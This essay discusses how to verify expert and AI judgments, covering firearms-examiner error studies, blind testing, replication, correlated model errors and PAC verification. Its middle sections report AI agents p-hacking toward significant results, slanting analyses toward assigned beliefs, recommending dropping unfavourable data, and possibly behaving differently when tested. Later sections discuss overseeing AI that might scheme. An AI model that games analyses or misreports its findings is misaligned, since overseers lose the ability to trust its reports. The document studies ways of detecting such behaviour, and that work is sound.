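Many older firearms studies were easier than real casework. Examiners had to match bullets or cartridge cases to a set of guns that always included the right one, so they could do well by picking the closest match. In four such studies, they made only two false positives in about 10,000 answers. The Ames study sometimes left out the right gun. Examiners in that study made 22 false positives in 1,443 definite answers about cartridge cases from different guns, a rate of 1 in 66 with an upper limit of 1 in 46.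 The 1 in 66 rate is nearly 80 times the rate in the easier studies.

PCAST considered Ames the only well-designed firearms study at the time. PCAST wanted at least two such studies from separate groups, so it concluded that firearms comparison didn't yet have foundational validity. Two more large studies followed.

In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) chose guns and steel ammunition to make comparison difficult. Their 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets (upper limit 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (upper limit 1.57%). In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) used guns that had been in circulation. Their 228 examiners made five false positives in 1,811 comparisons. The false positive rate among definite answers about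 different guns was 0.9% (upper limit 2.1%).

The results behind these averages again vary widely. About 80% of the examiners in the study by Monson and colleagues made no errors with bullets, but one wrongly matched 4 of 18 pairs from different guns. A defendant would learn little about that examiner's reliability from the average. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, found that results varied so much between examiners, guns and types of ammunition that they advise against summarizing their study with overall rates. In June 2025, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published a working group's recommendations on what their results mean for casework, training and testimony.

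### When the examiner declines to answer

The low error rates in these studies also depend on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. When Monson and colleagues gave examiners bullets from different guns, 20 answers were false matches, 961 were correct eliminations and 1,861 were inconclusive. The table shows the false positive rate from the raw counts under three scoring rules:

| Study, comparing items from different guns | Inconclusive counts as correct | Left out | Counts as wrong |
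|---|---|---|---|
| Ames Laboratory, cartridge cases | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36.4% |

Monson and colleagues, who work for the FBI, argue that an inconclusive answer can't be an error because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Some bullets are too damaged to show this, and an examiner who says so is more useful than one who guesses. They consider it misleading to count inconclusive answers together with false matches, because only the false matches incriminate anyone.

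The statistician Maria Cuellar disagrees. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), she compares the examiner to a student who writes "inconclusive" on an exam. Her students wouldn't get credit for that, because it shows they don't know the answer.

Leaving out inconclusive answers causes a different problem. Guyll and colleagues imagine one technique that identifies all of 100 true matches and another that identifies one and is inconclusive about the other 99. Both would have a perfect score. PCAST prefers to leave these answers out because counting them can make a method look too accurate. If a method produced 990 inconclusive answers, ten false matches and nothing else, counting them all would give an error rate of 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong.

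A consensus of experts can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which examiners declared a match in 45 instances where the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. This is a reason to doubt some researchers' proposal that a panel of experts should decide whether each case contained enough information for a definite answer.

A test is more informative if it reports how often the source answers as well as how often its answers are right. Inconclusive answers can also be evidence. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners gave them for 36% of the comparisons between different guns, but only 6.5% of those involving the same gun. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive answer would make it about 85% likely that the guns were different. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive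 results to the defence.

### Volunteers and recognizable tests

Most participants in these studies are volunteers. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest in the study by Monson and colleagues, 173 took part, and PCAST warns that better examiners are more likely to volunteer. Participants also know they are taking a test, so they can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" more often. In a survey, firearms examiners said about 20% of the results in their routine casework were inconclusive, compared with more than 50% in some studies.

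The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid this by slipping mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report 570 decisions from 51 such cases. None of the decisions was unsatisfactory, though examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite correct answer inconclusive. If all 570 decisions were independent, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.5%. But decisions within a case are related, and if only the 51 cases are independent, the limit is about 6%.

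Monson and colleagues think their study couldn't have been blind in this way, partly because they needed participants' consent. A single laboratory can run such blind tests more easily. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston set up its programme without substantially increasing its budget, though smaller laboratories might struggle to copy it.

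Examiners sometimes recognize a blind test. Houston's examiners earned a gift card for spotting one and owed the director a dollar if they mistook a real case for a test. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old. In 2025, Nicholas Scurich and several of the laboratory's staff compared the tests that examiners had spotted with those they hadn't. According to Undark, examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realized they were handling a test.

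Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked with Scurich, wrote that the data refute "the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as conducted so far. That is a lot to conclude from one laboratory, where three of 11 examiners spotted tests. The tests they spotted may also have been harder to judge than the others. Guyll told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions, and the journal that published the paper has opened an investigation into concerns about it.

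*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader criticism that doesn't depend on the Houston data. The researchers reviewed the existing studies and found that all of them had flaws serious enough to make them invalid. They conclude that nobody knows how often firearms examiners are wrong. The true error rate could be close to the published ones or much higher. Alicia Carriquiry, another statistician, agrees that the error rates are unknown, but told Undark that the field isn't junk science. She thinks the marks are informative and the problem is that examiners evaluate them subjectively.

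### Does a second examiner catch the errors?

Prosecutors and laboratories objected to the 2016 report as soon as it appeared. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama that it had substantial concerns about the report's logic. The Department of Justice doubted that the high Miami-Dade error rate applied to the FBI Laboratory, because a second examiner there checks the first one's work and would have noticed so many mistakes. It also proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates to find how often both would make the same mistake.

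Multiplying two examiners' error rates gives the chance that both err only if their errors are independent, as PCAST replied. The fingerprint study suggests they aren't, at least for false negatives. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the same-finger pairs they saw, including those with unusable latent prints. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude a same-finger pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate the real figure at 0.85%, which is about three times as high because some pairs mislead many examiners.

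The department's argument is stronger for false positives. No two examiners made the same false positive error, and in five of the six cases a large majority of examiners correctly excluded the match. A second examiner would probably have caught these errors, but only without knowing the first examiner's answer. To hide that answer, the laboratory would have to send the second examiner exclusions and inconclusive results as well as matches. PCAST knew of no laboratory that did this.

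### Setting the same test for an AI

An overseer could test the screening AI in much the same way, using compounds with known effects on the liver. The AI must not have seen the results for these compounds before. PCAST wants laboratories to publish test problems afterwards so that scientists can judge whether they were suitable. With an AI, publishing the answers may spoil the test for later versions, which could learn them in training. An independent laboratory could instead keep some compounds secret and let outside scientists inspect them in confidence.

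The compounds must also be as difficult as those the AI will face in use, so they should include safe compounds that closely resemble toxic ones and some unlike anything in the training data. If the test revealed that exactly half of the compounds were toxic, the AI could flag the most suspicious half, much as firearms examiners could pick the gun that matched most closely. The test also needs enough compounds. By the rule of three, an AI that wrongly flags none of 300 safe compounds could still flag up to 1% of safe compounds in use. If the 300 are slight variants of a few molecules, they are far from independent and the limit is much higher.

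The result applies only to the version of the AI that took the test, with the same settings. In one respect a fixed version is easier to test than a profession, because the overseer can't happen to get one of the five bad examiners out of 218. But a second copy of the AI is a poor substitute for a second examiner, since it is likely to make the same mistakes. Because an AI may behave differently when it expects to be scored, the overseer can hide test compounds among real ones, as Houston does.

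Finally, the overseer needs a rule for cases where the AI declines to answer. AI models differ widely in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of such questions in the company's AA-Omniscience test. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

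Suppose one AI gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 177 wrong and declines 123. Another gets only 600 right, but gets just 16 wrong and declines 384. If the overseer counts declining as wrong, the first AI scores higher, 70% to 60%. If the overseer leaves out the questions each AI declined, the second scores higher, 97% to 80%.

The overseer should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results, and tell the AI what it is. One option is to give a point for each right answer, take away c points for each wrong one and give nothing for declining. An AI then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above

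c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of four points, an AI should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The first AI would score −8 and the second 536. The right penalty depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which an overseer may be able to judge without knowing any chemistry. If a laboratory can cheaply test every compound that the AI declines to judge, the penalty should be high.

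## Replication as a test of observed regularities

A blind test measures how well an AI judges individual cases. An AI can also claim a general rule, such as the earlier claim that four out of five compounds containing a certain ring of atoms damage the liver. An overseer can look up those compounds in the records and confirm the figure. But if the AI found the rule by searching the same records, the pattern may be a coincidence that won't hold for other compounds. Scientists check for this by replication, testing the finding again on new data.

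### Why searching weakens a finding

Suppose a chemist predicts from theory that the ring makes compounds more toxic, then checks the records once. The usual measure of the result is a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the ring had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a chemist who is wrong about the ring still has a 5% chance of getting a significant result.

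Now suppose an AI checks 1,000 features of the compounds, none of which affects the liver. About 50 will give significant results by chance, and the AI can report the most impressive one. The records on the ring could be the same in both cases, even though the AI had a thousand chances of getting a false rule by luck and the chemist had only one.

In practice, some of the features will matter. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of significant findings that are true. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, α the significance threshold, and 1 − β the power, which is the chance that a study detects a true effect. Then

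share of positive findings that are true = (1 − β) × R / (R − β × R + α)

If an AI tests 10,000 hypotheses and one in 100 is true, the ratio of true to false hypotheses (R) is 1/99. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, it would detect 80 of the 100 true ones, but 495 of the 9,900 false ones would also pass. About 14% of its positive findings would be true.

Testing more hypotheses lowers the share of findings that are true only if the extra hypotheses are less plausible, as they usually are in a wider search. If the AI added 90,000 hypotheses that were all false, it would get another 4,500 false findings, and only 1.6% of its findings would be true. Ioannidis gives the example of a study of 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the study would find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 variants that have no effect.

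Bias lowers the 14% figure. If researchers turn 10% of the analyses that should have come out negative into positive findings, by redefining a group of patients or reporting only some results, the figure falls to about 5%.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but found his proof that most are false partly circular. They objected that his model greatly reduces how much evidence any study can provide. As written, his formula gives a p-value of 0.0001 no more weight than one of 0.049. Other critics have called his assumptions pessimistic, according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, a later assessment of the model.

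These disputes are about which numbers to put into the formula, and the overseer can influence some of those numbers. If the AI used a significance threshold of 0.1% and had enough data to keep its power at 80%, then 89% of its findings would be true.

Replication has a similar effect. If somebody retests all 575 findings on new data, with the same power and threshold, about 64 true ones and 25 false ones will pass again. About 72% of the findings that pass will then be true, and a third test would raise the figure to 98%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this case in response to Ioannidis, in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also cited a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of the links at least three times, and only six replicated consistently.

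### AI agents that search for a result

An overseer who reads only the final report can't tell how many analyses the AI tried. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling finding. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the worst of the four agents 98%.

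The agents sometimes adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had run, as a careful statistician would. This didn't solve the problem, because they had chosen the analyses after looking at the data.

The people using an agent may also encourage it to search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes experimenters who asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether it could find a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing unfavourable days. The hours of work involved used to limit this sort of search, but an agent can do it with almost no human effort.

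Reviewers may not notice when an AI agent has chosen an analysis that suits a particular belief. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs, such as being for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The agents tended to report results that suited their assigned beliefs. This tendency was weaker but persisted after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's views on welfare.

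Yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human expert reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could easily afford to keep trying.

Gunsilius and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They rerun it on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so λ times as often when the analysis looks favourable as it does overall, then

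corrected p-value = λ × original p-value

For example, if λ is 2.4, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.072, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The overseer doesn't need to know how the agent searches, but the method assumes that nobody adjusted the agent's instructions after seeing results. It also can't correct for faulty data.

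### Committing to the test in advance

Scientists already guard against this kind of search by preregistering studies, which means committing to a hypothesis, a test and rules for excluding data before they collect the data. An overseer needs little expertise to check the plan's date and compare the plan with the final report.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that preregistration protects against searching for an analysis that works only if the data don't exist yet. Somebody who already has the data can try 50 analyses in private and preregister the one that worked. The same problem arises when researchers use an AI's answers as data, because anyone can question a released model as often as they like.

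Thomas and colleagues therefore propose preregistering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was what share of a set of peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. They took the answer to be none, because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, and the answer was about half the time.

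The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on a series of models. When a combination produced a false effect, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first question and 72.7% for the second. In their own preregistered trial, it disappeared in six of seven cases. The false effects that survived may reflect biases that successive models share.

The screening AI could preregister its rule about the ring before a laboratory tests a new batch of compounds. It would have to specify which compounds the rule covers and what result would count against it. Otherwise, somebody could defend a failed rule by deciding afterwards that it never covered the kind of ring found in the harmless compounds.

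### How often published findings replicate

Psychologists drew wide attention to failed replications in 2015 with the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated published studies. The SCORE programme, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, has since covered the social and behavioural sciences more broadly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), part of that programme, reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 55.1% of the claims and 49.3% of the papers replicated.

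The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples don't explain most of the failures. The effects were usually smaller in the replications, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1%. Some shrinkage was likely because the researchers selected only positive findings, and luck is more likely to have inflated those than reduced them.

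The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The criterion with the lowest rate required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. A real effect that is much smaller than first reported fails this test. The criterion with the highest rate combined the original and new evidence, so the original result counted as part of the evidence for itself.

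The right criterion depends on how the overseer will use the finding. If they only need to know whether compounds with the ring are more toxic than others, a significant result in the same direction may be enough. If a company will use the figure of four in five to decide which compounds to abandon, a drop to two in five in the replication matters a great deal.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) also summarizes two SCORE checks that use the original data. One is reproducibility, which means getting the same result by repeating the same analysis on the same data. The data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that researchers tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, those figures were 91% and 77%.

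Robustness means getting a similar result from a different but reasonable analysis of the same data. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the new analyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite.

A finding can pass both checks and still be a coincidence, because everyone is analysing the same data. Across the programme, the different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so an overseer can't assume that a finding that passes one check would pass the others.

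Other teams tested whether people or automated methods could predict the outcome of a replication without running it. People were right 76% of the time with one method and 78% with another, each scored on the measure that favoured it most. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about what current AI models could do.

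Tyner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single replication. It can fail because of bad luck or an unnoticed difference in conditions, or succeed because it repeats the original mistake. Suppose laboratories usually test compounds with the ring at higher doses than other compounds. The ring would then be associated with liver damage in new records, just as it was in the old ones, even if it were harmless.

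### When the original researchers blame the replicators

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate sometimes reply that the replicators lacked the necessary skill. Skill clearly mattered in a case studied by the sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser called a TEA laser. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken on somebody from it.

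Even the scientists with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins explains that the wire between a large capacitor and an electrode had to be short. Somebody with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, while somebody who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

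Everyone could agree on whether a laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. The gravitational-wave detectors that Collins studied next gave no such sign. The physicist Joseph Weber had claimed to detect these waves, but nobody confirmed it. A good detector would find the waves if they were strong enough to detect, and nothing if they weren't. So nobody could tell which detectors were good without first settling the question the detectors were supposed to answer.

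Collins later named this problem the experimenter's regress. In a summary of *The Seven Sexes* (1975), he explains that the only direct way to tell whether someone has done a skilled experiment properly is whether they got the right result. In a controversy, people disagree about what the right result is, so the original researcher can keep blaming the replicators almost indefinitely.

A researcher who blames a failed replication on the replicators' lack of skill is sometimes right. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge it required. But a researcher whose finding is false can offer the same defence, so an overseer needs a way to test it.

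Replicators can show their skill on a case where everybody agrees on the answer. If a laboratory can't detect damage from a well-known liver toxin, its failure to find damage from a flagged compound means little. If it can, that failure is harder to blame on a lack of skill, although the new compound might require a technique that the old one didn't.

*Many Labs 5* (2020) tested the defence. The researchers chose ten replications from the 2015 psychology project whose designs the original authors had criticized before the data came in. Only one of the ten had given a significant result. The researchers revised the procedures and had experts review them. Several laboratories then ran both the 2015 and revised procedures for each study. The median study had about 1,280 participants in total.

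| Version of the study | Median effect (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 |
| Replication in the 2015 project | 0.11 |
| New replication, 2015 procedure | 0.04 |
| New replication, revised procedure | 0.05 |

The revisions did almost nothing to bring the effects back. Ten studies are a small sample, and expert reviewers can correct only the faults they can put into words, so the replications might still have lacked some tacit skill. But the original authors had complained about the designs, which the revisions improved.

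SCORE provides a second, rougher test. Some of its replications used existing data that the original researchers hadn't analysed, and so required no experiment. If the replicators' poor experimental skill explained most failures, these replications should have succeeded far more often than those that collected new data. They succeeded for 51.4% of papers, compared with 47.8%. The comparison isn't clean, because the two groups came from different mixtures of fields, and effects shrank less in the replications that used existing data.

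Psychologists still argue about what makes two experiments the same. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) studied psychologists running replications and found that the work forces them to think about what should count as the same experiment and the same result. An AI's developer could similarly object that an overseer's test was not the same experiment, for example because the overseer worded a request badly. The overseer can reasonably ask the developer to supply the wording in advance and then hold them to the result.

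### What makes a second check independent

A second test raised the share of true findings from 14% to 72% only because each false finding had just a 5% chance of passing again. That holds if whatever produced the first mistake is absent from the second test. Different ways of checking the rule about the ring remove different sources of error:

| Second check | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it can miss |
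|---|---|---|
| Same analysis, new compounds | A coincidence in the first records | A bias in how laboratories make such records |
| New analysis, same compounds | A result that depends on one choice of method | A coincidence in the records |
| New AI, same compounds | A mistake peculiar to the first AI | A coincidence, or a mistake that both AIs make |
| Liver-cell tests on new compounds | A coincidence or a bias in the old records | A difference between cells in a dish and a living liver |

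Asking another AI is often the easiest of these, but it may add little. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that AI agents may make the same mistakes because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods. The people reviewing their work can also share biases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two AIs wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

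p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 5% and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.36, it is nearly 2%. If an AI with errors this correlated rechecked the 575 findings, about 194 of the 495 false ones would pass, instead of the 25 expected with independent errors. Only about a quarter of all the findings that passed would be true.

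Gorbett and colleagues measured that correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate also depends on how often each model is wrong individually, so choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing one from another company.

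Adding more models doesn't fix the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average.

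Human experts share mistakes too, but perhaps fewer of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, although more accurate models make fewer errors.

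Running the same AI many times can still test whether a result depends on the choice of method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents each analyse the same immigration data 20 times. One agent's methods were as varied as those of human teams, and the other tried nearly three times as many models. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. Assigning the agents an anti-immigration view didn't shift their overall estimates, unlike in Miao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because each agent there had to pick a single result out of 100.

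But the agents' conclusions were less reliable than their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared support in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. An overseer can guard against this by deciding beforehand which estimates would count as support and ignoring the agent's conclusion.

### Claims that nobody can test

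Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has suggested that researchers in scalable oversight could learn from how scientists discover new truths. Scientists judge ideas partly by whether they solve a real problem or correctly predict the result of an experiment. An overseer can often see this without understanding the idea. Hubinger has less confidence in peer review, because researchers in some fields have learned to produce results that please reviewers but don't replicate.

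His suggestion covers more than outcomes. He points out that some fields make progress without new experiments, and that philosophers may never run one. He also credits researchers who work on a problem in good faith and share what they find, and markets, where people can bet on an idea long before anyone knows whether it works.

Bets are useful when an outcome is slow to arrive, but someone eventually has to check the outcome to settle them. We know that SCORE's forecasters were right about three-quarters of the time only because other researchers ran the replications. If nobody could ever test a claim, an overseer would have no way to tell whether a confident forecaster was accurate.

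Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the most important claims about AI have no outcome that anyone can safely observe. Researchers can't find out whether a powerful AI is safe by giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how much they can infer from that about its behaviour elsewhere.

In one of their examples, an AI writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Taken as independent evidence, the ten papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if they all assume the same wrong theory of how AIs behave, they could all be misleading. Other researchers might replicate every experiment without noticing the error, because it would be in how the results were interpreted and not in the results themselves.

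Physicists have often corrected mistaken theories because later experiments contradicted them. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. If an AI is dangerous, the first evidence against a mistaken theory about it might be a catastrophe.

I think Hubinger's comparison with science is still useful for the many claims people can partly test. Nobody can quickly find out whether a new drug will harm the liver after 30 years of use. But if an AI says it will because the drug builds up in liver tissue, a laboratory can look for the build-up within weeks. The AI's reason is wrong if the laboratory finds none. If it does find build-up, the overseer still has to decide whether that would cause harm, and the evidence may come only from other drugs.

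## Checking a claim about data with less data than it took to find

A replication usually needs about as much data as the original study. An overseer may have only a few hundred test results, while the company behind the AI learned from millions. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether someone could check what a company had learned with much less data than the company had needed to learn it. They hoped such checks would also make some scientific findings cheaper to replicate.

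They treat the problem as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover (here, the company) makes a claim and a weaker verifier (the overseer) checks it. Under a good protocol, the verifier nearly always accepts an honest prover's claim and almost never accepts a bad claim from a dishonest prover, however much computing power that prover has.

Cryptographers already have ways to prove that a company ran a program as promised. But a company could run its training program perfectly on skewed data and get a bad model. Goldwasser and colleagues' method, PAC verification, checks the result against fresh cases instead. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

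### When a nearly perfect rule exists

In this theory, a hypothesis is a rule that gives every case one of two labels, such as toxic or safe. Its loss is the share of cases it gets wrong, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. The hypothesis class is the set of rules under consideration. The tolerance, ε, is the largest gap the verifier will accept between a hypothesis's loss and the lowest possible loss.

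The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule labels a compound toxic if its solubility in fat is at or above some cutoff, and safe otherwise. A single compound can be labeled either way, depending on the cutoff. But with two compounds, no rule labels the less soluble one toxic and the more soluble one safe, so d is 1. If there are a million families of compounds, and each rule has a separate cutoff for each family, d is a million.

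If the class contains a rule that is never wrong, learning a rule with a loss of at most ε takes on the order of d/ε labelled cases. If d is 1,000,000 and ε is 0.01, that is 100 million cases, ignoring constant factors. Checking someone else's rule takes about 1/ε² cases, or 10,000, no matter how large d is. The verifier tries the rule on fresh cases and accepts it if its error rate is at most about 0.9%.

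Learning takes more data because a flexible class of rules contains many that fit a small set of cases but fail on others. The verifier has only one rule to test, and the prover chose it before anyone drew the fresh cases. This is the same as a blind test. By the rule of three, if the rule gets all of 300 fresh cases right, the verifier can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%.

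### Is an error rate of 15% good?

In most real problems, no rule is perfect. The verifier then wants to know whether

loss of the proposed rule ≤ lowest loss of any rule in the class + ε

A rule's error rate is easy to measure on fresh cases. The lowest error rate in the class is harder to establish because it depends on every rule, including those nobody has tried. Without it, a rule that is wrong 15% of the time could be the best available or a very poor one.

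An overseer who can't tell whether errors come from a hard task or from dishonesty is easy to cheat. Suppose a company pays people for their data in proportion to how much it influences an AI. The company could calculate the correct influence scores, halve them all and save half the money. An auditor might find that the halved scores predict the AI's behaviour with an error of 0.22 and assume that the task was hard, when the correct scores would have had an error of 0.022.

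*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) uses this example to argue that auditors should check how close the scores are to the best possible ones. Calculating such scores can take a lot of computation. One earlier project trained three million small neural networks to do it. In the paper's protocol, the auditor retrains the AI only about 1/ε² times, where ε is the allowed gap from the best possible scores, however many people contributed data.

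For rules that label cases, Goldwasser and colleagues ask the prover for a certificate of loss, which is evidence that no rule in the class can do well. Suppose the prover's rule calls a compound toxic if its fat solubility is at least 5 on a ten-point scale. Out of 1,000 compounds, this rule gets 150 wrong: 75 toxic ones below 5 and 75 safe ones at 5 or above. A higher cutoff would still miss the 75 toxic compounds, and a lower one would still wrongly flag the 75 safe ones, so every cutoff mislabels at least 7.5% of the compounds. The verifier only has to confirm on fresh compounds that about 7.5% are toxic and below 5 and about 7.5% are safe and at 5 or above, without trying any other cutoff.

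This doesn't prove that 15% is the best possible. If the 75 toxic compounds all lie between 3 and 5, and no safe ones do, a cutoff of 3 would get only 75 compounds wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that there is always a certificate for at least half of the lowest possible loss, but there may not be one for more. The verifier can therefore be confident only that the proposed rule's loss is at most about twice the lowest possible.

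For a single cutoff, the certificate saves no data, because the verifier could learn a good cutoff from about as many cases as it takes to check one. The certificate helps when there are, say, a million families with separate cutoffs. It then lists two percentages for each family, and the verifier tests the whole list at once instead of measuring two million percentages. For d families, the number of cases needed grows roughly with √d instead of d. This works for much the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Repeats appear early in a random sample, and if the list is badly wrong, they don't follow the pattern the list implies.

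In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, however, an honest prover needs more data to produce the certificate than it would need just to learn the rule.

### How much data checking can save

The saving also depends on ε. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that about √d/ε⁶ cases are enough to check rules with d cutoffs, though they expected that the exponent could be reduced from 6 to 2. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2023) lowered it to 2.5. Their technique also works for rules that call a compound toxic if its solubility falls in any of d ranges, and their protocol shows that a rule is within ε of the best, not just within a factor of two.

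In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) reached 2 for rules made of ranges. Their prover sends a full description of how common each kind of case is and how often it has each label. Testing such a description is normally impractical. With 100 yes-or-no features per patient, just testing whether every combination of features is equally common takes about a thousand trillion patients.

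But the verifier only needs to know whether the description gets the loss of any rule in the class wrong. These rules are the "bounded distinguishers" of the title, a limited set of ways to tell the description from reality. If none of them reveals a difference, the verifier can use the description to work out how well every rule in the class performs.

The table compares these results for d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

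| Task | Formula | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule within ε of the best | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Checking, Goldwasser and colleagues | √d/ε⁶ | 1,000 trillion |
| Checking, Mutreja and Shafer | √d/ε^2.5 | 100 million |
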